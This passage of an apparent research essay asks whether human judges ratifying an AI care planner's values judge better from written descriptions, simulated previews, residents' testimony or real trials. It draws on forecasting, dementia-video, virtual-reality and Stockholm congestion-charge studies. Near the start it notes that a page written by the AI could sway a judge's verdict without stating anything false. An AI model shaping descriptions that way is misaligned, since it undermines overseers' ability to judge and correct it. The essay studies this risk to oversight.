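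In the care home example, focalism leads readers to overestimate the effect of whatever the page mentions. Suppose a resident spends 20 minutes of a 16-hour day wanting to go out and feels 6 points worse during that time. The locked door then lowers their average mood for the day by 6 × 20/960, or about 0.13 points. A reader who imagines four hours of this expects a drop of 1.5 points and may reject a good home. If the page opens with the Friday concert instead, the same error can make the reader approve a bad home. The page's writer, which may be the AI, can therefore influence the verdict without stating anything false.

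The remedy takes little effort. The fans completed their diary on paper, and a description could likewise include an hour-by-hour timetable of an ordinary Tuesday. A preview has less of an advantage over a description that includes the dull parts.

### Losses that people recover from

After a loss, people find reasons why it was not so bad. Gilbert and colleagues call the mental habits behind this the psychological immune system. People mostly don't notice it working, so they leave it out when they forecast how they will feel, an error called immune neglect. This error should affect forecasts about bad events much more than forecasts about good ones, because people do not work in the same way to dampen their joy.

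Gilbert and colleagues compared how happy people predicted they would be with how happy other people, or the same people later, said they were. They asked students about break-ups and new relationships, professors about tenure (a permanent post), and voters about an election for governor of Texas. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | People reporting |
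|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up, about two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 | 36 |
| New relationship, about six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 | 57 |
| Tenure refused, up to five years on | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Tenure granted, up to five years on | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Preferred candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 | 15 |
| Preferred candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 | 10 |

People were too gloomy about all three bad events. Their forecasts for the good events were more accurate, and only the tenure forecast was significantly too high. Across the three studies, the average effect size (a correlation, r) was about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones.

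The samples are small, especially the seven professors who had recently failed to get tenure. The first two studies also compared different people. Some of the students had probably ended the relationship themselves, and the professors who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it. The election study avoids this problem because it followed the same voters. It also gives some evidence of the immune system at work. Before the election, supporters of the losing candidate rated George Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and did not expect to change their minds. A month after his victory they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

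A laboratory experiment tested the explanation more directly. Researchers told students that they belonged to the worst of three personality types, as classified by either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer's classification is easier to dismiss, so people should recover from it faster. But the students who only predicted their reactions expected to feel bad for just as long in both cases.

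Immune neglect makes readers more likely to reject a care home wrongly. Someone who reads about giving up a house after forty years imagines the day of the move and expects that grief to last. They may not foresee that the resident will soon be finding fault with the old house, for example by telling visitors it was damp.

Similarly, people who are ill or disabled tend to rate their quality of life higher than healthy people expect they would rate theirs in the same condition. The physician Peter Ubel, the economist George Loewenstein and their colleagues have studied this gap. Gilbert and colleagues also cite research suggesting that even cancer and paralysis affect long-term happiness less than one might expect. Focalism and immune neglect would both produce such a gap, since healthy people picture the wheelchair but overlook meals, friends and getting used to the disability. Part of the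 gap may also come from the rating scale. A patient who answers 7 out of 10 might mean 7 for somebody on dialysis, whereas a healthy person compares dialysis with perfect health.

The gap affects ratification before anyone writes a description, because many of the choices that trained the care planner came from residents' families, who were forecasting too. If healthy relatives overestimate how miserable life in a wheelchair is, the planner will learn to prevent falls even when residents lose most of their company and independence. A healthy judge who then reads about the resulting home will probably share the relatives' belief and find the balance reasonable. Because judges are bad at catching mistakes they would have made themselves, an error that normally makes people too gloomy leads here to a mistaken approval.

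### Present tastes and present moods

Projection bias is the tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Loewenstein and colleagues expressed it in a simple formula in 2003:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value to the future self + α × value to the present self

When α is 0, the forecast is correct. When α is 1, the person assumes that their tastes will never change.

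Suppose a 50-year-old judge rates independence 9 and company 4, but at 85 will rate independence 5 and company 8. If α is 0.5, the judge predicts that independence will be worth 7 and company 6, and so wrongly ranks independence first. The judge would prefer a planner that leaves residents alone, and might reject one that had correctly learned what 85-year-olds want. Projection bias therefore favours whichever specification suits the judge's present tastes, whether or not it is sound.

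The hot-cold empathy gap concerns passing states such as fear, pain and hunger. People who are calm and comfortable underestimate how strongly such a state will affect them, and people in one underestimate how differently they will see things when it has passed. A judge reading at a desk may learn that staff answer the night bell within 25 minutes and think this acceptable, but 25 minutes is very long for a frightened resident who needs the toilet. The calm reader is too lenient here, so this error is likely to cause false approvals.

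Someone judging in a hot state makes the opposite mistake. A son who spent last night at the hospital after his mother's fall may approve any home with enough locks and sensors.

### How large is the error?

Researchers dispute the size of the impact bias. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that much of it comes from how researchers ask the question. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they report how happy they are in general, and the researcher does not mention the event. But people who have just imagined the event may take the first question to mean how they will feel when thinking about it, in which case their prediction and their later report are about different things.

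Levine and colleagues tested this on 394 students before the 2008 American presidential election. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The two groups gave almost the same answers. Obama's supporters, for instance, averaged 7.43 and 7.50 respectively on a nine-point scale.

After Obama's victory, the researchers again asked some students the general question and others the specific one. Among supporters of his opponent, John McCain, those asked the general question were far happier than predicted, with a gap of 1.44 in Hedges's g, a standardised measure on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For those asked the specific question, the gap was only 0.05. Across both camps, predicted and reported happiness correlated at 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one.

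In a follow-up, 75% of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the election. Another study showed that clearer wording helps. Students predicted how happy they would be in general after an exam grade lower or higher than they expected, and the two predictions differed by 4.1 points. When two extra questions made the meaning clear, the difference was 2.2 points.

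Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 people. The average overestimate was 0.55, but it depended heavily on what researchers later asked participants and when.

| Question after the event | Asked at once | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis omitted many contrary studies, misclassified and miscoded studies, and pooled conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, reported that Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They rejected much of the recoding and replied that, in both analyses,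 the bias was largest for general questions after a delay.

One disagreement was over what counts as "at once", and the rejoinder includes an experiment on it. People who had read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately after the article averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered a few questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The predictions were fairly accurate for how people felt immediately after reading, but much too high for how they felt after two minutes of doing something else.

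Later work has not settled the matter. In *Be optimistic or be cautious* (2022), 96 people predicted how they would feel when someone accepted or rejected their offer in an allocation task. They overestimated their pleasure by 0.60 points and their displeasure by 0.49 (Cohen's d of 0.47 and 0.41). This supports Wilson and Gilbert, because the forecasts were about a specific event. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, a 2024 review, reports that people sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes predict correctly. In two meta-analyses, 66% of the articles focused on inaccuracy, so the literature may make people look worse at forecasting than they are.

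Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their lives overall. An event's effect on someone's average mood is roughly its strength while they are paying attention to the event, multiplied by the share of time they pay attention to it. People seem to predict the strength reasonably well but are much worse at predicting the share.

A developer could therefore ask the judge how bad it is to want to go out and find the door locked, and use the forecast to estimate how often that happens. This works less well for loneliness, which can lower a person's mood all day without their thinking about it.

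Most of these studies asked students about elections, exams and football, and moving into care is a much bigger change. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences, as having a child may do. The meta-analysis in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) found that people predicted their happiness inaccurately for both transformative and ordinary events, with no systematic difference between the two. This is mildly encouraging for judges of care homes, but the comparison covers only happiness and assumes that the two kinds of event do not differ systematically in other ways.

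### What a preview could correct

A preview leaves the judge much less to imagine. If the simulation is accurate, the judge no longer has to guess what "assisted bathing" involves. The preview also includes the rest of the day, so the judge doesn't have to remember to consider it. This should reduce focalism, though a judge who has come to inspect the locked door may still focus on it all week.

In a preview, the judge also reacts to events instead of to a mental picture of them. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases with a novel virtual reality-based paradigm* (2023), participants predicted stronger feelings than they had when they experienced the events in virtual reality. A preview might therefore correct exaggerated forecasts. But a virtual fall is milder than a real one, so some of those forecasts may have been right about the real event.

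Previews could narrow the hot-cold gap for some states. A simulation can wake the judge at three in the morning and make them wait 25 minutes for a nurse, but it can't easily give them a painful hip.

Projection bias would mostly remain, because a 50-year-old would still judge the simulated home by the tastes of a 50-year-old. Immune neglect would mostly remain too, because after a week the judge still has to forecast the second month, based on the days when the loss of home is freshest. Reports from long-term residents may be more useful for that forecast.

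A judge must approve some things that don't depend on how a resident feels, such as privacy, honesty and fairness. Suppose the planner puts hidden cameras in the bedrooms and has staff tell a widow with dementia that her husband will be home for supper. She feels safe and looks forward to the evening. A perfect forecast of her feelings would be favourable, but it would not settle whether anyone may film her or lie to her. Nor would it settle whether it is fair to make the home pleasant by taking nurses from a poorer district. A judge who lived through the week as that resident would need a written description to learn about the cameras or the district's loss of nurses.

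## Experiments that compare experience with description

In theory, a preview should correct several of the mistakes readers make. Researchers test this by giving some people a description and others something closer to experience, then comparing their answers. The studies so far cover topics such as dementia care, a stretch of coast and a road toll, but not an AI's values.

### What counts as a better verdict

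Experiments can easily show that a preview changes people's minds. This is useful to know because a preview that never changed a verdict would take more effort than a description and add nothing to it. But if a judge rejects a care home after reading a description and approves it after a simulated week, the second verdict may be better or worse than the first.

A verdict is stable if the judge would give it again later without learning anything new. It is coherent if it fits the judge's other verdicts. Someone who would pay £10 a month to add a garden to a home, but would want £40 off to accept the loss of the same garden, has put two prices on it. Stability and coherence are convenient to study because researchers can check them without knowing the right answer, but a stable and coherent verdict can still be wrong.

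The most demanding standard is agreement with how people judge the outcome once they live with it. Approval of the care planner would meet this standard if the residents who moved in still approved a year later. This comes closest to the error rates in the first section, although residents may accept a bad home because they have got used to it.

A fair comparison also gives both groups the same facts. If the preview group learns more facts, a longer description might have worked just as well.

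### Two minutes of video

Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009), in *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, studied 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read everyone a description of advanced dementia, an incurable condition in which people can no longer talk understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Ninety-four of them, selected at random, then watched a two-minute video narrated with the same description. It showed a woman not responding when people talked to her, being pushed in a wheelchair and being hand-fed puréed food.

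Everyone then chose the care they would want in that condition. Life-prolonging care included everything a modern hospital can do. Limited care allowed hospital admission and antibiotics but not resuscitation, and comfort care aimed only to relieve symptoms. Six weeks later, a researcher telephoned to ask again and reached 89% of each group.

| | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
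| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Knowledge of the condition (0–5) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Changed their choice within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The video changed many people's choices and made them much more stable. One might suspect that the stability is partly an illusion, because a group that nearly agrees on one option has less room to change. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

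κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the description group, 71% gave the same answer twice, compared with about 56% expected by chance. In the video group, 94% did, compared with about 72% expected by chance. The video group was still more consistent after correcting for chance agreement (κ = 0.79, versus 0.35 for the description group).

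The stability of people's answers also sets a lower limit on how many were wrong. If people's values stayed the same over those six weeks, anyone who changed their answer gave at least one wrong answer out of two, so at least 14% of the description group's answers and at least 3% of the video group's were wrong. Stability doesn't set an upper limit, because a memorable image could lead everyone to give the same wrong answer both times.

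One result suggests that the video informed people instead of merely swaying them. Across both groups, people with high health literacy, meaning they were good at reading medical vocabulary, were more likely to choose comfort care (adjusted odds ratio 4.1). So the video moved people towards the choice favoured by those who probably understood the description best. However, health literacy was correlated with education, good health and being white, so that choice may partly reflect people's backgrounds.

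The trial had other weaknesses. The interviewers knew who had seen the video, and the researcher who filmed and edited it also made the follow-up calls. Volandes and colleagues used footage of only one patient and warned that a video can favour a particular view. Viewers see that the patient doesn't answer but learn little about what her days are like for her, so the video is closer to a vivid description than to a preview. Researchers also can't compare the choices with later experience, because people with advanced dementia cannot say whether they chose well.

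A similar trial, included in the meta-analysis *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, involved 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. All heard a description, and half also received a six-minute video and a checklist. In the video group, 68% would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of the others. The effect was large even though these patients were already seriously ill and had less to imagine than the healthy visitors to the Boston clinics. The checklist may account for some of the effect.

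Later trials were much bigger but provide less evidence about the quality of verdicts. *Video Intervention and Goals-of-Care Documentation in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Volandes, Zupanc and colleagues, 2023) followed 10,802 patients in 14 hospital units. Each unit switched at a random time from usual care to a programme in which trained nurses and social workers discussed patients' goals with them, often with the help of videos. The share of patients with such a discussion in their records rose from 50% to 62%. But the programme's staff wrote notes on only 56% of its patients, and showed about one video for every two patients they assessed. The result is evidence for hiring staff to hold these discussions, and the trial measured whether a conversation was recorded, not whether the patient reached a better decision.

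The trial closest to the care planner took place in 360 American nursing homes. Staff in 119 of them offered residents or their representatives a choice of five short videos on admission and every six months (Mor 2025, *PROVEN*). Among about 12,500 long-stay residents with advanced illness, the programme did not significantly reduce hospital transfers or burdensome treatments over a year, or increase hospice use. One possible reason, suggested in the IMPACT Collaboratory's *Mitchell and Mor share results of PROVEN trial on advance care planning*, is that many homes barely carried out the programme. Care also depends on doctors, families and staffing, so residents might have made better choices without changing the care they received. Similarly, a good procedure for inspecting an AI's values before ratification can fail because busy people skip it.

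### A coastline in hectares and from the air

A computer model can show land exactly as the figures describe it, which allows a stricter comparison. Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, asked 288 students about Holme, a low-lying part of England's Norfolk coast. Sea defences there determine how much of the land is freshwater nature reserve, tidal mudflat or farmland.

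Each student made 16 choices between the present arrangement, which had 93 hectares of reserve and 30 hectares of mudflat, and an alternative that would add £1 to £30 to annual water bills. One group read the areas in hectares, another saw each option as a flight over a three-dimensional model, and the rest got both. All the students had already seen maps and photographs of the site. The flights followed fixed routes on an ordinary computer screen, so students could not explore freely as they could in a full simulation.

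The team estimated from the choices how much each hectare of reserve and each pound on the bill affected an option's appeal. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the value of a hectare in pounds. In the group that read figures, for instance, the estimates were 0.0286 for losing a hectare and 0.0306 for paying a pound, so the group valued a lost hectare at £0.93 a year.

People usually value a small loss more than an equal gain, although standard economic theory predicts that they will value the two about the same. Economists call this gain–loss asymmetry. Bateman and colleagues expected it to be stronger when people had trouble picturing what the numbers meant.

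| How students saw the options | Hectare gained | Hectare lost | Difference | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | £0.22 | £0.93 | £0.71 | 4.2 |
| Virtual flight | £0.15 | £0.49 | £0.35 | 3.4 |
| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | £0.39 | 3.7 |

The flight halved the difference between the two prices, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in the groups that saw it. Bateman and colleagues took this as evidence that virtual reality brings answers closer to people's underlying preferences. However, the difference shrank largely because both prices fell, and students who saw the flight still valued a lost hectare more than three times as highly as a gained one. The ratios between the prices are imprecise, since each price for a gain has a standard error of about £0.10, but they give little reason to think that these students were much more coherent.

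Participants' choices were more consistent with the flight than with figures, and most consistent with both. The error variance, which measures how unpredictable choices are after the model accounts for the land and the cost, was 1.94 for figures, 1.46 for the flight and 1.20 for both together. The lower variance with both is a reason to give a judge the written description as well as the preview.

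The study doesn't show which price is right. A loss of 50 hectares may look alarming on paper and modest from the air, and the aerial impression could be the more accurate one. But a flight also leaves out facts that a written description could include. Students wanted less mudflat, for example, and Bateman and colleagues point out that the mud supports valuable wildlife that most people don't know or care about.

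Part of the gain may also come from better design rather than experience. The same paper cites research by Judith Hibbard and colleagues in which people tried to choose the best health insurance plan from a set of satisfaction ratings. They picked an inferior plan 45% of the time, but only 16% of the time when the researchers added visual information. A developer should therefore compare a preview with the best description it can produce, so that it doesn't credit the preview with gains that a better description would also bring.

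### The footbridge on paper and in a headset

The largest changes in verdict come from moral dilemmas. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, a trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave the dilemma to 40 people, mostly women studying psychology. Half read it and answered two questions. The other half used a virtual-reality headset that placed them on the bridge, with the man in front of them and the workers shouting for help, and they could push him with a joystick.

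Of those who read the dilemma, 20% thought pushing the man was morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Of those who faced it in the headset, 70% pushed him. When the team repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 10% of the readers thought pushing him was morally acceptable, 10% said they would do it, and 63% of those in the headset pushed him.

In 2014, Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found a smaller change with dilemmas in which people divert the threat instead of pushing someone. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), describes the design. Forty people faced the same dilemmas as text and in virtual reality. On average, they sacrificed one person to save several in 76% of the text versions and 95% of the virtual ones. People who read the text first changed their answers more, while those who started in virtual reality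 tended to stick to the same principle in the text versions.

Because of this order effect, a judge who tries the preview before reading the description may just repeat the verdict they reached in the preview. Reading the description first and writing down a provisional verdict would at least reveal any disagreement between the two methods.

It is unclear why the headset makes such a difference. Patil's and Francis's teams both suggested that seeing the victims makes letting them die feel worse than harming one person. But Pucci and Gagliardi report a later experiment that found no significant change in what people did when the deaths were made more visible and audible. The two groups in Francis and colleagues' study also had different tasks. Readers gave an opinion, while people in the headset had to act after a voice told them they could save the workers by pushing the man. The joystick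 probably wasn't responsible, because another 40 people gave similar answers to written dilemmas whether they used a joystick or a keyboard.

The effect is not universal either. In two studies of traffic dilemmas covered by the review, with 178 people in total, participants mostly spared the young over the old, and it made little difference whether they read about the accident or saw it in virtual reality. Virtual reality also does not always make people gentler. In a scenario about interrogating a terrorist, people who experienced it virtually used physical torture much more often than people who read about it.

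None of this shows whether readers or people in the headset judged better. Philosophers still disagree about the footbridge, and no one can check the answers against later experience because nobody has to live with the result. Heart rates rose by about five beats a minute in the virtual dilemma and hardly changed while people read, so people in the headset may have taken the deaths more seriously, or they may have been too agitated to think.

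A milder version of the problem could arise if a care planner moved one aggressive resident to a locked room to protect five others. A judge who reads the policy might object to locking anyone up, while a judge who spends the preview among the five frightened residents might approve. A judge who spends it in the locked room could easily object. Descriptions can be slanted too, but a single page can present all six residents, whereas a first-person preview has to start from one of them.

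### Learning probabilities from simulated outcomes

Questions about probability have right answers, so researchers can measure accuracy directly. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer tested participants on seven well-known problems that people often get wrong, and on an investment decision based on a statistical analysis. Participants read each problem and could also run a simulation that produced one outcome after another. Even people without statistical training made accurate inferences after watching the outcomes, and many preferred to learn this way.

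The sensors in the planner's home show why this could help. Suppose a resident falls on 1% of nights, and a sensor detects 90% of falls but also gives a false alarm on 10% of the other nights. In 1,000 nights there will be ten falls, nine real alarms and 99 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. Someone who ran through those nights would notice this at once, but a reader who sees "detects 90% of falls" may well assume that most alarms are real, and so fail to see why the night staff have started to ignore them.

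This kind of simulation leaves out the rooms and the people, keeps the counts, and produces hundreds of fairly sampled outcomes in minutes. A week in the home has only seven nights and would probably include no falls. People who see only a few outcomes tend to give rare events too little weight, which is one form of what psychologists call the description–experience gap.

In a 2009 study by Stephen Fiore and colleagues, people who saw a more lifelike, three-dimensional simulation of forest fires formed more accurate beliefs about the risk. In all these studies, though, the researchers built the simulation from known probabilities, whereas a preview of the care home depends on a forecast.

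### Asking someone who has been there

A person can use someone else's report of an experience to predict their own enjoyment without having to simulate the experience. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested this kind of testimony with five-minute speed dates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). A woman predicted how much she would enjoy a date with a man after seeing either his photograph and profile or a single enjoyment rating that another woman had given her own date with him. Time reported that the profile included his height, home town and favourite film, book and food.

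Thirty-three women and eight men took part, and 25 of the women made predictions. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that after predicting, each woman also received the information she had not yet seen, so everyone went into the date knowing the same things. The women who had relied on the stranger's rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. An experiment with 88 students, who predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, had the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement at 30 to 60 percent.

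Yet both participants and independent judges thought that information about the event itself would lead to better predictions. A judge free to choose a method might therefore ask for the page and decline the interview with a resident.

A stranger's rating works because it already reflects everything that happened on the date, including whether the man listened, which no profile mentions. How well it works depends on how similarly people react. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's ratings of the same experience. If one averages the ratings of k people, the correlation with what a new person will feel is

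ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If ρ is 0.5, one report gives a correlation of 0.50, ten reports give 0.67, and an unlimited number would give 0.71. Interviewing ten residents would thus achieve nearly all that testimony can. If people react very differently and ρ is only 0.1, ten reports give 0.23 and no number of reports can exceed 0.32. In that case the judge should find residents who resemble the people who will live there, instead of interviewing more residents.

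In the speed-dating study, the match was easy because both women were students at the same university and the date lasted five minutes. Matching is harder in care homes because the residents available for interview are those who stayed, and people who hated the place may have moved out or died. Some residents may also not want to criticise the staff they depend on. A developer would need to include former residents and keep the answers confidential.

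The competing description also contained little information. A profile that lists a favourite film gives little idea of what a date would be like, and a well-written page about a care home might compare better with testimony. Walsh and Ayton (2009) note that forecasts can be improved without testimony, because Peter Ubel and colleagues found that people made less exaggerated forecasts about ill health after exercises that drew their attention to how people adapt. A page about a care home could easily include such an exercise.

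For an unprecedented outcome, no witness exists until somebody lives through a trial of it.

### Seven months of the Stockholm congestion charge

Stockholm held such a trial in 2006, charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city. Few residents had asked for it. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls, but the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Opponents of the charge then called for a referendum, expecting to win. The authorities scheduled the vote for after the trial, and *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that this timing proved crucial.

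The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July. *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a study of the first five years, gives the price as €1 to €2 per crossing, depending on the time of day, with a maximum of €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%. The city then switched the charge off, so when people voted in September, they had recently experienced the streets both with and without it. In the city, 53% voted to keep it. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and a majority of all votes cast in the county were against the charge. It returned permanently in 2007.

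Eliasson compared six surveys that asked how people would vote. The figures leave out those who did not know.

| Survey | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
| 2004, after the announcement | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| December 2007, permanent charge | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

These surveys allow a rough check against the most demanding standard. If the 2011 figure is what people think after years of living with the charge, opinion was 34 points away from it before the trial and 15 points away during the trial, so four months of experience had closed more than half of the gap. The surveys sampled different people and covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson found that this made little difference.

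Why people changed their minds is less clear. The charge may have worked better than they had expected. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) supported this explanation soon after the trial, calling the visible improvement in travel times pivotal. If they were right, the trial corrected people's bad forecast of the charge's effects, as a preview should.

Eliasson's later analysis raises doubts about whether people came to support the charge because they saw its benefits. People who believed in the benefits were always more likely to support the charge, but belief grew only slightly during the trial. By 2010 and 2011 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest can't explain much of the change either. Support rose from 15% to 53% among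 drivers who paid often, and by similar amounts among people who never paid.

People may also have feared crowded trains, technical failures and disruption to their own routines, and relaxed when these did not happen. Eliasson accepts that this played some part but doubts that it could produce such a large and lasting rise in every group. Learning that these fears were unfounded would be a good reason to change one's mind, unlike status quo bias, the preference for whatever is already in place.

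Eliasson also suggests that people came to associate the charge with different things. Most people have no settled view on how to allocate road space efficiently, so they borrow an attitude from something familiar. Before the trial, the charge may have resembled a tax or a restriction on freedom. Later it could look more like a measure to protect the environment, which most people in Stockholm favoured. Over the same period, the share of newspaper articles that were positive rose from 3% to 42%, and the negative share fell from 39% to 22%. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, 2009) found that public opinion shifted when the coverage did, so it is unclear whether residents were reacting to the roads or to the news about them.

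Other cities give some idea of how much the trial mattered. Attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, were similar to those in Stockholm before the trial. *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, by the campaign group T&E, notes that Edinburgh voted before introducing a charge and clearly rejected it. But the cities differed in many ways. In Gothenburg, opinion was still split 50/50 after a year of charging, according to KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, perhaps because congestion there was less serious to begin with. This is modest evidence that people don't come to like every charge simply because it exists.

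The surveys also show that people's reports of how they have changed can be unreliable. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When asked in 2007 about the same year, only 13% said so. People also reported cutting their car trips by an amount equivalent to 5 to 10% of traffic, when private trips had fallen by about 30%. Residents of a new care home may likewise be able to say whether they approve of it now, but not how much their opinion or habits have changed. A developer who wants to measure those changes should ask them before they move in and again later.

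A comparable trial of the care planner would put it in charge of one real home for seven months. This would avoid forecasting and rendering errors, because real nurses would be working a real rota. However, the AI would be acting before anyone had approved it. Stockholm could switch off its charge when its trial ended, but ending this trial would not undo a resident's broken hip. Trials are therefore poorly suited to the large, irreversible outcomes for which ratification matters most.

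### Where the evidence is missing

All four standards have some support, but not from the same method.

| Standard | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes | On the footbridge, 10–20% endorsed pushing on paper and 63–70% pushed in a headset | No one knows which answer is better |
| It is more stable | After the dementia video, 6% changed their choice instead of 29% | The video showed the condition from outside |
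| It is more coherent | The virtual flight halved the difference between gains and losses | The ratio barely moved |
| It agrees with later judgement | Strangers' ratings predicted enjoyment, and the Stockholm trial moved opinion towards its later level | Neither involved a simulation |

The last row is the most problematic for previews because none of the studies of videos or virtual reality followed participants into the outcome they had seen. Testimony and a real trial did bring people closer to what they would later feel or think.

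Researchers could make this comparison with people who are about to move into a care home. They would randomly assign each person a good written description of the home, a simulated stay or interviews with residents, then ask for a verdict on the home and ask again a year after the move. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in false approvals from 40% to 20%, the invented figures from the first section, they would need about 80 verdicts on bad homes for each method.

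## What a short stay cannot show

Anyone running such an experiment would have to decide how long the simulated stay should last. Even a week, which is a long time to spend in a simulation, is very short compared with the years a resident may spend in the home. The judge would probably miss events that happen once or twice a year. They would go through the upheaval of moving in, leave before getting used to the place, and then give a verdict from memory.

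### Faults that appear one day in 200

Suppose the planner keeps a single nurse on duty at night and sends that nurse next door whenever another home has an emergency. On one night in 200, a resident who rings for help waits until morning. If a fault appears on a share p of days, independently from day to day, each day has a chance of 1 − p of passing without it. The chance that a stay of n days reveals the fault at least once is therefore

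1 − (1 − p)^n.

A short stay without faults is weak evidence that faults are rare. If the judge sees no fault in n days, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the highest daily fault rate that would still produce that record 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 days without a fault, the rule gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. The rule is too rough for a single week, giving 43% when the exact figure is 35%.

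| Length of stay | Chance of seeing a one-in-200 fault | Highest fault rate still plausible after a clean stay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.4% | 35% |
| 30 days | 14% | 9.5% |
| 365 days | 84% | 0.8% |
| 598 days | 95% | 0.5% |

By this standard, a judge can't rule out a fault that occurs one day in three after a week without trouble. If every faulty specification had just one fault, which appeared on one day in 200, a week's preview would let through about 97% of them, compared with the invented figure of 40% for written descriptions in the first section. A written page could cover the night nurse in one sentence, if the forecast included the emergencies.

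Faults may also cluster. If most emergencies happen during the winter flu season, a week in June will probably reveal nothing, and seven days scattered across the year would be more informative than seven in a row. For faults that affect residents separately, such as a missed dose of medicine, thirty judges could each live a different resident's week. They would cover 210 resident-days, raising the chance that at least one of them sees a one-in-200 fault from 3.4% to 65%. The extra judges wouldn't help reveal the absent nurse, because the whole home is without a nurse on the same night.

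### Sampled odds and stated odds

A judge could remember that a week is too short to rule out rare faults, but people who sample outcomes tend to give rare events too little weight. The best-known demonstration of this description–experience gap is *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004).

In one experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of options with different payoffs. Half read each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for money.

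In one problem, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

The main reason is that people took small samples. The median student drew 15 times, or about seven times from each option, which is similar to the number of days in a week at the care home. A one-in-ten event has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the loss problem, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did.

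Small samples are accurate on average, but they lead more people to underestimate a rare event than to overestimate it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and an event has a 10% chance on each draw, they should see it twice on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 of them will see it once or never, while 323 will see it three times or more. Most of a panel of judges could therefore underestimate a risk even if the preview sampled days fairly.

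In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found a smaller average gap than earlier research had, 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, but on the same measure it nearly vanished when both options were risky. People sampled the options a median of 20 times, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome.

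Which kind of choice a judge faces is debatable. A judge who thinks of their familiar home as safe is choosing between a safe option and a risky planner, and is likely to give the planner's rare faults too little weight. If they recognise that the familiar home has rare failures too, both options are risky and the gap may be small.

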